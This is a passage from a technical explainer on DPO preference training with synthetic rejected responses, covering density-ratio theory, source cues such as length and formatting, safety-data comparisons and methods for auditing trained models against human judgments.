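| Qwen3 14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF scored highest on all three models, but its lead over SPACE was one point or less. SPIN scored about the same as supervised fine-tuning on the same winners, a result much less favorable to self-play than the original SPIN results. On GSM8K, the gaps were somewhat wider for the 4B model, which scored 85.7% with fine-tuning, 86.3% with SPIN, 87.2% with SPACE and 88.6% with SPIF.

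Li and colleagues also prove that the game approaches its equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds. The proof applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas developers use the last policy. It also requires β to grow with the number of rounds. In a longer run with the 4B model, scores stopped improving after the third of six rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fixed winners, since training a model to imitate a distribution can't improve it further once it matches that distribution.

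## When the learned reward stops tracking human preferences

With synthetic losers, the score that DPO learns measures how typical a response is of the winner source $p$ relative to the loser source $q$. It therefore ranks responses as people do only if $\log(p/q)$ rises whenever the reward behind people's choices rises.

In the three-response example, suppose raters prefer B to A 70% of the time. Training on judged pairs would put B's reward above A's by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. With synthetic losers from the reference model, A and B have density ratios of 2 and 1.2, so A's reward is higher by $\log(2/1.2)\approx0.51$. More data won't fix the disagreement, because both rewards are correct estimates of different quantities. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on judged pairs produces B about 4,800 times as often as A, while the one trained on synthetic losers produces A 165 times as often as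 B.

Wang and colleagues show in the SPACE paper that if a response drawn from an equal mix of real and generated texts has an optimal reward of 2, it has an 88% chance of being real, regardless of how raters judge it.

### When the two rankings agree

The log-ratio can always be split into a part that follows the raters' reward $r$ and a remainder $c$:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}+c(x,y),$$

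where $\tau$ is a positive constant. The rankings agree if $c$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. This is the case when the winner source is a copy of the loser source that RLHF has trained to its optimum on the raters' own reward, because then $p\propto q\,e^{r/\tau}$. Two responses end up in the wrong order if the difference in $c$ outweighs the difference in $r/\tau$. In the example, with $\tau=1$, A's advantage in $c$ is 1.36, which more than cancels B's advantage of 0.85 with raters.

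The score stops matching human preferences if the loser source produces two responses equally often and the winner source more often produces the one that raters like less. The score then depends only on how often each response appears among the winners. This happens with A and B because the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25.

Won and colleagues' formula for the ideal losers leads to the same requirement. If the target is a model that raters would like better, the losers must be worse than the winners only in ways that matter to raters.

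Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that real models can come close to this in *Dr. SoW*. They scored responses by $\log(\pi_{\text{strong}}/\pi_{\text{weak}})$, using two existing models without further training, and checked how often the better response scored higher in RewardBench, a set of response pairs with human-verified labels. Across 221 combinations of Llama and Mistral models, agreement with the labels rose with the gap between the two models' Arena-Hard scores. With almost no gap, agreement was near 50%, no better than guessing. One pair of Mistral 7B models, with added instructions for each type of prompt, reached 82.6%. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference data labelled this way raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 17.8 points, to 40.7%.

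Xu and colleagues recommend a base or fine-tuned model as the weak one and a preference-trained descendant of it as the strong one. Such a pair nearly satisfies the condition above because preference training is the main difference between them. Using it takes little compute, partly because someone else has already done that training. Models of different sizes are less closely matched, even within one family, because they also differ in knowledge, length and formatting. A benchmark gap alone isn't enough. Meta's official instruct model had a high Arena-Hard score but broke the pattern, which Xu and colleagues attribute to more intensive fine-tuning rather than closer agreement with human preferences.

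### Winners that are frequent but not preferred

A dataset of trusted responses shows what its writers usually write, which may not be the best answer. In *FormulaSPIN*, Xie (2026) inspected 500 reference formulas from a dataset for turning plain-language requests into spreadsheet formulas. About 18.3% could have been shorter or more idiomatic. For example, some added five cells one by one where the fine-tuned model had written a single SUM. Because training treats the reference formula as the winner and the model's formula as the loser, it favors the clumsier form wherever the dataset uses that form more often than the model does.

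This estimate comes from one researcher's inspection, not a survey of spreadsheet users, but it is conservative in one respect because a formula has a checkable result and only a few sensible forms. The *Index SLM Technical Report* notes that for open-ended writing, a single reference response is rarely the only best answer. For those prompts, its developers scored sampled responses with a reward model instead of relying on the source of each response.

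### Source cues

A source cue is a surface feature, such as length or phrasing, that reveals which source a response came from. Curci and colleagues calculated how well a single feature identifies the winner when one fixed model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers. If the feature appears in a share $s_w$ of winners and $s_l$ of losers, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the winner with probability

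$$\frac12+\frac12\,|s_w-s_l|.$$

Suppose 80% of winners and 10% of losers contain a section heading, while 90% of winners and 60% of losers are correct. The heading identifies the winner 85% of the time and correctness only 65%. If the two features are independent within each source, the log-ratio of a wrong answer with a heading is about 0.7, and that of a correct answer without one is about −1.1. Training would then prefer the wrong answer. (These numbers are illustrative.)

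Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't shrink the difference, and averages over a dataset can hide it. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one for mathematics but fewer for code, the two may use headings equally often overall, but a language model can still learn a separate cue for each kind of prompt. Drawing both winners and losers from many models weakens a cue only if the models vary within each kind of prompt.

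Length was a strong cue in some of the pairs that Curci and colleagues generated and absent in others.

| Winner source | Loser source | Winner is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, judged | Many models, judged | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

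Length differences between chosen and rejected responses can be much smaller in human preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzed a dataset in which chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

The OLMo 2 pairs also trained poorly, so length can't be the whole explanation. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting, excluding length, in answers to GSM8K problems. A simple classifier that used only features such as bold text and hash marks ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models. During DPO, the implicit reward also ranked winners above losers more often on single-pair data than on judged data, by about 27%, although the single-pair models scored lower on benchmarks.

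These results fit the explanation that the models learned source cues, but they don't prove it, because the theory also predicts high training accuracy when two sources differ greatly in quality. Curci and colleagues did not remove the cues and retrain, because the relevant cues vary between kinds of prompt and nobody can list them all in advance. They also sampled every response at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most likely wording and may have made the cues stronger than at a higher temperature.

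Judges respond to such features too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer, that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight imbalance in length, and that human annotators systematically reward sycophancy. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for comparing chatbots, argues that many of these effects reflect how people judge rather than labelling errors. Relying on such a cue is therefore not always a mistake. The cue's weight depends at least partly on how much raters care about it when the pairs are judged, but only on how much the sources of the winners and losers differ when the losers are synthetic. A mild preference for detail among raters can't justify a dataset in which the winner is longer 87% of the time.

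One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so a tie between a long and a short response discourages the model from rewarding length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Moya and colleagues that traces DPO's reliance on irrelevant features to two properties of the data. Winners may have more of an irrelevant feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with quality. Training on ties reduces this reliance overall, and the paper's method selects the ties expected to have the greatest effect. But someone has to establish that the responses are equally good, which brings back some of the judging that synthetic losers were meant to avoid.

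### Safety training with winners from stronger models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of preference data for safety training. They first fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and safety data. They then trained each model with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the responses and the labelling method.

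In three of the datasets, the rejected response was always the model's own. The preferred response was the one humans had chosen in the original dataset, one from GPT-4o, or one from a larger open model. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a set generated by the model itself, by all six small models, or by those six plus five stronger models. The original human-labelled pairs served as a baseline. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests to which the trained models gave a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

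| Winner and loser | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over own response | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o over own response | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model over own response | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 |
| Best and worst from six models | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28 |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 |
| Human-labelled pairs | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 |
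| Best and worst of own responses | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 |

The choice of data barely affected general ability. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general prompts, each model's average scores on five benchmarks stayed within about two points of each other. A developer who looked only at such benchmarks would have missed the safety problem.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the datasets with synthetic losers differ from the self-generated one in both the source of the responses and how they were labelled. On average, replacing GPT-4o winners with judged responses from 11 models lowers the rate of harmful answers by 32 points, and replacing those with judged responses from the model itself lowers it by only 8 more. Most of the improvement came with the change from labelling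 responses by source to labelling them with a judge. But we can't attribute the 32 points to the judge alone, because the 11 models can supply both winners and losers, which also makes a response's source less predictive of its label.

The smaller gap also depends on how harm is measured. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. By this measure, the pool of 11 models gave the best or tied-for-best result on all six models trained with DPO. The results table doesn't include those models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the synthetic rejected samples made them less safe or just failed to make them safer.

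The training curves look like those of a model that has learned to recognize the source. When GPT-4o wrote the winning responses, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier separated winners from losers with nearly no overlap. With the model's own judged responses, the loss fell slowly. Across all models and datasets, the safest models came from data that the classifier could separate moderately well. Pairs it could barely separate also gave worse results, perhaps because they contained little information about safety.

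Wang and colleagues then looked for the cue by testing three suspected features on the pairs with human-chosen winners. Matching the average length of winners and losers lowered the rate of harmful answers from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting artifacts raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses brought it to 53%. None of the three features was therefore the main cause.

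The density ratio may also explain this, though the paper doesn't test it. The models had already learned from 50,000 safety examples before DPO. If they refuse harmful requests about as often as GPT-4o does, the density ratio for refusing is close to 1, and the pairs teach them to write like GPT-4o but almost nothing about when to refuse. Comparing the refusal rates of the two sources before DPO would test this.

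### Losers that beat their winners

Some synthetic rejected responses are better than the reference responses they are paired with. Li and colleagues point out that in self-play, the reference response can be no better than the model's response, or partly worse, for a sizeable share of prompts. They describe the resulting signal as ambiguous or misspecified.

If the label means that people prefer the first response, then a pair whose second response is better has a false label, and the developer should correct or remove it. In noise-contrastive estimation, the label means only which source each response came from, so it is true however good the second response is.

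Removing such pairs also changes what DPO learns. In the three-response example, A beats C in 25% of the pairs and C beats A in 5%. These 5-to-1 odds give the score difference its correct value of $\log 5$. If raters prefer A, a quality filter would remove the second group as noise. A would then always beat C, and the best score difference would be infinite. Filtering by quality may be a good decision, but it means training on judged pairs instead of synthetic losers, so the density-ratio formula no longer describes the result.

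Spreadsheet formulas make the issue measurable, because a program can check whether two of them give the same result. At the start of self-play, 71.4% of the formulas that Xie's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model generated were identical to the reference, and 83.9% gave the correct result. So about 44% of the formulas that differed from the reference were still correct, and by the last round this share had risen to 51%. As the model improves, a larger share of the rejected formulas differ from the reference only in style.

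Xie calls the resulting gradients contradictory because the same correct form can be the winner in one pair and the loser in another. In noise-contrastive estimation, these opposing pairs determine the odds. For a user who only wants the correct result, they waste training effort, and the experiment shows that this hurts performance. The table shows scores in percent for different weights on losers that give the correct result.

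| Weight of correct losers | Same formula as the reference | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play (fine-tuning only) | 68.2 | 81.1 |
| 1 (plain SPIN) | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| 0 | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| 0.1 | 72.3 | 85.4 |
| Adaptive, at most 0.25 | 74.9 | 87.1 |

Ignoring the correct losers raises the share of correct results by 4.5 points over plain SPIN and barely changes how often results match the reference. Xie's method also ignores formulas that fail to run, which may explain a little of the gain. The smaller differences are less certain. Based on the published shares, the adaptive weight should have stayed between about 0.13 and 0.14, so it is unclear why it did so much better than a fixed weight of 0.1.

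Few tasks have such a checker. For other tasks, a larger gap between the sources of chosen and rejected responses means that fewer rejected responses are better than the chosen ones, but it also strengthens the cues that reveal which source a response came from.

### Responses unlike either source

If neither source ever generates a response, it appears in no training pair, so the loss does not directly constrain its score. Suppose the three-response example has a fourth response, D, to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.001. If the network happens to give D an implicit reward 1 higher than A's, then at β = 0.1 the policy generates D about 88 times as often as A. D does not change the loss on the training pairs.

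Kyunghyun Cho, in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, objects that minimizing the DPO loss on any fixed set of pairs need not make a good response much more likely than an arbitrary sequence that is not in the data. He proposes drawing the pairs from the current model as often as possible, so that training covers the responses the model generates, but he reports no experiment. This is easier with synthetic losers than with judged pairs, because new losers need no judge. Once the policy starts to generate D, D appears among the new losers and its score falls.

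*What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response can't appear in any pair. But in real networks all responses share the same parameters, so an update on one pair changes the probabilities of many other responses, and their scores depend on how the network generalizes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied this generalization on judged data. They compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same six language models and used the same data and loss. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated versions of the test responses, but about as accurate or better on mathematics and code. Razin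 and colleagues trace the weakness to the implicit reward's reliance on individual tokens, which means that raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

They also ruled out the idea that implicit rewards are worse because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. In a task that required finding a closed route through a graph, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the same model couldn't produce any valid routes. A policy can therefore rank pairs almost perfectly and still give poor answers.

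Scores can still be useful for responses from outside the two sources. In *Dr. SoW*, the ratio of the strong and weak models' probabilities often picked the better RewardBench response, even though those models had not written the responses for the test. But they had learned from far more text than a typical DPO dataset contains, so a short run on a few thousand pairs may not generalize as well.

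### The ceiling of imitation

When training makes the policy equal to the winner distribution, raters who compare its responses with new ones from the winner source will prefer the policy's response half of the time. Pure imitation can't exceed this 50% win rate, even if the winners match what people want in every other way.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also found that adding the current model's own responses to the training data did little to make up for low-quality winners. A 10% share of such data raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality winners, compared with a rise from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality ones.

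A policy can pass the ceiling if its target overshoots the winner distribution, as the delta learning results suggest. But overshooting improves the responses only if the density ratio ranks the best ones correctly. Suppose raters prefer B to A 70% of the time and A to C 80% of the time, and their preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on synthetic losers almost always writes A. It wins about 50% of comparisons against the winner source, no more than imitation would. A policy trained on judged pairs almost always writes B and wins 68%. If raters instead preferred A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, always writing A would win 64%, so overshooting would improve on imitation.

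Matching the winner source is still worthwhile if the model starts well below it. In the SPACE experiments, self-play raised accuracy from 37.7% to 46.0% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 35.9% on IFEval. Self-play with 50,000 winners also did better than supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 winners. In the T-SPIN experiments, Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same 50,000 winners, and self-play averaged 42.56% against 40.65% for fine-tuning. These benchmarks mostly reward correct answers and following instructions exactly, which the winner source is likely to do more reliably than the starting model. The gains are evidence that synthetic losers can teach such skills, but they don't measure whether people prefer the trained model's responses.

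## Testing a trained model against human judgments

A low training loss shows that the policy can distinguish preferred responses from synthetic rejected ones. A developer needs human comparisons to find out whether people prefer the policy's own responses. A few hundred comparisons can expose a bad dataset if the developer collects them before training, when the dataset is still easy to replace.

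### Auditing the losers

The developer draws about 200 training pairs at random, hides which source wrote each response, shuffles the order and asks people which response they prefer. The share of pairs in which they prefer the rejected response estimates how often the source label disagrees with human preference. With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends at most 7 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

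Several people should judge each pair, because they often disagree. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, analyzed a dataset with repeated judgments and found that annotators were split on 46% of its pairs. For harmlessness, annotators agreed fully on 87% of pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) notes that annotators make more errors when the preference is slight, so it helps to record how strong each preference is.

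When the loser is better in only a small share of pairs, rater error also inflates the measured share. Suppose raters pick the wrong response 10% of the time, whichever one is better, and prefer the loser in 15% of pairs. The loser is then actually better in only about 6% of pairs, because $(0.15-0.10)/(1-0.20)\approx0.06$.

The audit can't show what DPO will learn from the pairs. People may prefer most of the winning responses for being correct, while the policy learns to add headings.

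### A classifier for source cues

A logistic regression can measure how well length and formatting alone predict which response in a pair is the winner. The developer trains it on the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headings, bullet points and bold phrases, then tests it on prompts it has not seen. An accuracy near 50% means that these features reveal almost nothing about which source a response came from. At 90%, a model trained with DPO could rank nine in ten pairs correctly without using their content.

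Low accuracy doesn't rule out a problem with the dataset, because the sources may differ in features that the developer left out. But if the classifier is given every word, almost any dataset with human winners and model-written losers would fail the test. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) used word frequencies to separate human text from the output of seven models. The classifier ranked a random generated text above a random human one more than 99.99% of the time, even after paraphrasing. The human texts did not come from the same tasks, so differences in subject matter may have helped the classifier.

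Running the length and formatting classifier on the audited pairs is more informative. If it still picks the chosen response where people prefer the rejected one, length and formatting cues conflict with human preference on those pairs.

The classifier also can't predict how the trained model will use a cue. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a linear layer on top of frozen vision-language models to score real image captions above edited copies. Two thirds of the copies were exactly as long as the originals, and on average the copies were only about 5% shorter. On the safety and bias part of a benchmark, the learned score still correlated with length, at −0.57 for the 2B model and +0.44 for the 8B model. A developer should therefore also measure the correlation between length and the implicit reward after training.

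### Training logs

During training, four quantities are worth logging on both training and held-out pairs: the log-probability of the winners, that of the losers, the score gap (the difference between the two implicit rewards), and the divergence from the reference model. The log-probabilities need separate curves because the score gap can grow while the winners' probability falls. This fall is a reason to read some of the policy's responses, but it can also be a normal result of an overshooting target.

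The developer has to sample new responses from the policy to estimate the divergence, because other models or people wrote the training pairs. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether its responses have improved.

A growing gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses is not evidence that the model's responses are improving, because training can widen the gap using any feature that distinguishes the two groups. If the developer swapped all the labels, the gap would still grow, but the policy would learn to imitate the originally rejected responses.

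Li and colleagues found that a model can become much more accurate on the training task while barely improving on a benchmark of judged responses. They changed one word or phrase per caption, three, or every one they could edit (13.6 on average), and more changes made the edited captions easier to recognize. Across these three settings, accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose from 82.0% to 97.3% and then 99.6%, while accuracy on the benchmark was 67.3%, 67.3% and 68.1%. The models were trained with a ranking loss from the same family as DPO's, not with DPO itself.

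Learned scores can also mislead when used to select responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) had each of three reward models pick the best of up to 405 responses. A standard Bradley-Terry model gave its picks the highest scores of the three, but a separate model standing in for human preference rated those picks lowest.

Developers can still use the training logs to choose checkpoints. They can save several checkpoints at increasing divergence from the reference model and have people compare the responses, instead of keeping the checkpoint with the widest gap between preferred and rejected responses.

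### Agreement on held-out judged pairs

After training, the developer computes the implicit reward for both responses in each pair that people have judged. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response people preferred has the higher reward. Computing the rewards requires both the policy and the reference model, but the value of $\beta$ doesn't affect which response ranks higher.

The public datasets HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena contain human choices, while GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback and Nectar. High accuracy on UltraFeedback or Nectar therefore shows agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

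Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models trained separately on the same judged pairs. They used three language models and three training datasets. The table gives their average accuracy in percent and the figures from Razin and colleagues' comparison, which used models trained on UltraFeedback.

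| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three datasets (2024) | Same dataset | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| Three datasets (2024) | Other datasets | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| UltraFeedback (2025) | Same dataset | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback (2025) | Reworded or translated responses | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback (2025) | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |

In the 2024 comparison, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the tests on other datasets, though the average gap was only about 3 points. On new pairs from the training dataset, the gap was zero in one of the two comparisons and over 10 points in the other.

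Rewording can have a much larger effect in extreme cases. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a few fixed responses, with statements of agreement as winners and statements of disagreement as losers. The explicit reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original wording perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. A held-out set should therefore include responses whose wording differs from the training data.

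Explicit models also did better in a more recent test, *RMGAP* (2026). On pairs that reflect diverse preferences, the explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.0%, while the implicit reward of the 8B Tülu 3 DPO model scored 55.4%. The two models learned from different data, so the form of the reward explains only part of this gap.

All of these models learned from judged pairs, so low accuracy after training on synthetic rejected samples doesn't prove that those samples caused it. A developer can check by training an explicit reward model on the same synthetic pairs. If that model also agrees poorly with human judgments, the data are the more likely cause.

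### Public reward-model benchmarks

Some benchmarks already contain response pairs that can be used for this test. Ai2's original RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. When it launched, three of the top five models on its leaderboard were DPO models, which the benchmark scores by their implicit rewards.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version. Most of its 1,865 cases have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than they did on the first version, and the best reached 77.2%.

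Wang and colleagues reported the following percentage scores in September 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest average in their comparison. GPT-4o is an older general model used as a judge.

| Benchmark | Content | Skywork V2 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | One correct response among four, in most cases | 78.2 | 64.9 |
| PPE, human preference | Human votes between two responses | 70.6 | 67.7 |
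| PPE, correctness | Problems with known answers | 75.1 | 67.1 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 scenarios | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors, with controlled style | 82.6 | 73.1 |
| JudgeBench | Responses that differ in correctness | 73.4 | 59.8 |

The human-preference part of PPE is the most relevant here because its labels are people's votes. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a response is correct, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's judgments match people's preferences.

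RM-Bench is the most useful of these for source cues. It has three good and three bad responses per prompt, in different styles, which gives nine pairs. In the hard pairs, the bad response has the more elaborate style. *WildReward* (2026) lists scores of 88.9% on the easy pairs, 71.9% on the normal ones and 42.1% on the hard ones for an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. The score below 50% means the model chose the worse, more elaborate response in most of the hard pairs.

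Overlap with the training data can inflate any of these scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of one Skywork model removed 4,957 training pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Models with similar scores can also differ widely on a specific skill. Li and colleagues trained two scorers that reached 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at recognizing made-up details.

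### Pairs from a single source

For the next test, the developer samples two responses to each prompt from the same model and has people pick the better one. Because both responses have the same source, differences between sources can't explain the implicit reward's accuracy. Length and formatting still vary between samples, so accuracy is worth reporting separately for pairs of similar length.

The developer can run this test on pairs of responses from the winner source, the loser source and the policy. Pairs from the policy matter most because they show whether the implicit reward can rank the responses users would receive.

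Li and colleagues found this kind of failure in a scorer they trained to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, the scorer was right only 36% of the time, well below chance. When it chose among 16 captions from one model, the captions it picked mentioned objects missing from the image more often than randomly picked ones did, in all four settings. The scorer was a linear layer on a frozen model, so a full DPO run might behave differently.

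Rejected samples that no one has judged don't always have this effect. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* trained reward models to prefer the true continuation of a web document to other continuations. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text improved their scores on both versions of RewardBench.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In an audit of 200 pairs, people prefer the loser in 30 (15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%). After training, the implicit reward ranks winners above synthetic losers 95% of the time. On pairs whose two responses come from the same source, its ranking matches human preferences only 58% of the time.

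A score that matched people's choices exactly would rank the winner first in about 85% of the pairs, not 95%. If the implicit reward ranks the loser first in 10 of the 200 audited pairs, it must rank the winner first in at least 20 of the 30 pairs where people prefer the loser. Together with the low same-source accuracy, this suggests that the policy has mostly learned to recognize the source. If the classifier reached 90% from length and formatting alone, those features are the first cues to check. If it reached only 55%, the policy may be using the sources' phrasing, or the winners may be much better than the losers.

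The 58% could also be low because two responses from one model are often close in quality, which makes them hard to rank. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model picked the response humans preferred in 59.6% of 376 general chat pairs, and a proprietary one did so in 74.2%. So 58% is within the range of ordinary reward models, though better ones exist.

Disagreement among raters also limits how often a score can match their judgments. If two raters agree on only 65% of the same-source pairs, and every rater is equally likely to depart from the majority view on any pair, no score can match a single rater more than about 77% of the time. The test also needs enough pairs to distinguish agreement from chance. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 58% agreement runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. With 400 pairs, it runs from about 53% to 63%.

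The developer can separate these explanations by comparing accuracy on same-source and mixed-source pairs in which people's preferences are equally strong. If accuracy on same-source pairs rises to 80% when preferences are strong, the low accuracy was mainly caused by pairs in which people had only a weak preference. If it stays near 58%, source recognition is the more likely explanation. Neither result shows whether the policy writes better responses than the reference, because a model can get better at writing responses and still rank them badly.

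### Comparing the policy with the reference

To test the responses themselves, the developer gives new prompts to both models, samples one response from each and asks people which they prefer, again with the source hidden and the order shuffled. About 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

The policy may win only because it writes more. One way to control for length is to fit

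$$\log\frac{P(\text{policy wins})}{1-P(\text{policy wins})}=a+b\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of the policy's response minus that of the reference model's. The estimated win rate at equal length is $\sigma(a)$. If the policy wins 60% of all comparisons but $a=0.12$, its length-controlled win rate is only 53%.

Both figures are worth reporting, since a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information. If the policy's responses are almost always longer, there is little data near $\Delta=0$, and the estimate depends heavily on the regression. Asking both models for answers of a fixed length is then a fairer test, although it no longer measures how they normally respond.

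Automatic benchmarks such as AlpacaEval can track progress between human evaluations. Lin and colleagues used its length-controlled win rate to compare two ways of labelling new pairs for two further rounds of DPO. The win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the pairs and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. But the judge is a language model with its own biases, so a final decision still needs human evaluation.

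A win over the reference also doesn't show that the preference labels helped. To test that, the developer needs control runs, such as fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone and DPO with random labels. Li and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of a 2B model's own responses. The share of the model's captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with labels from an automatic checker, and to 41.2% with random labels.
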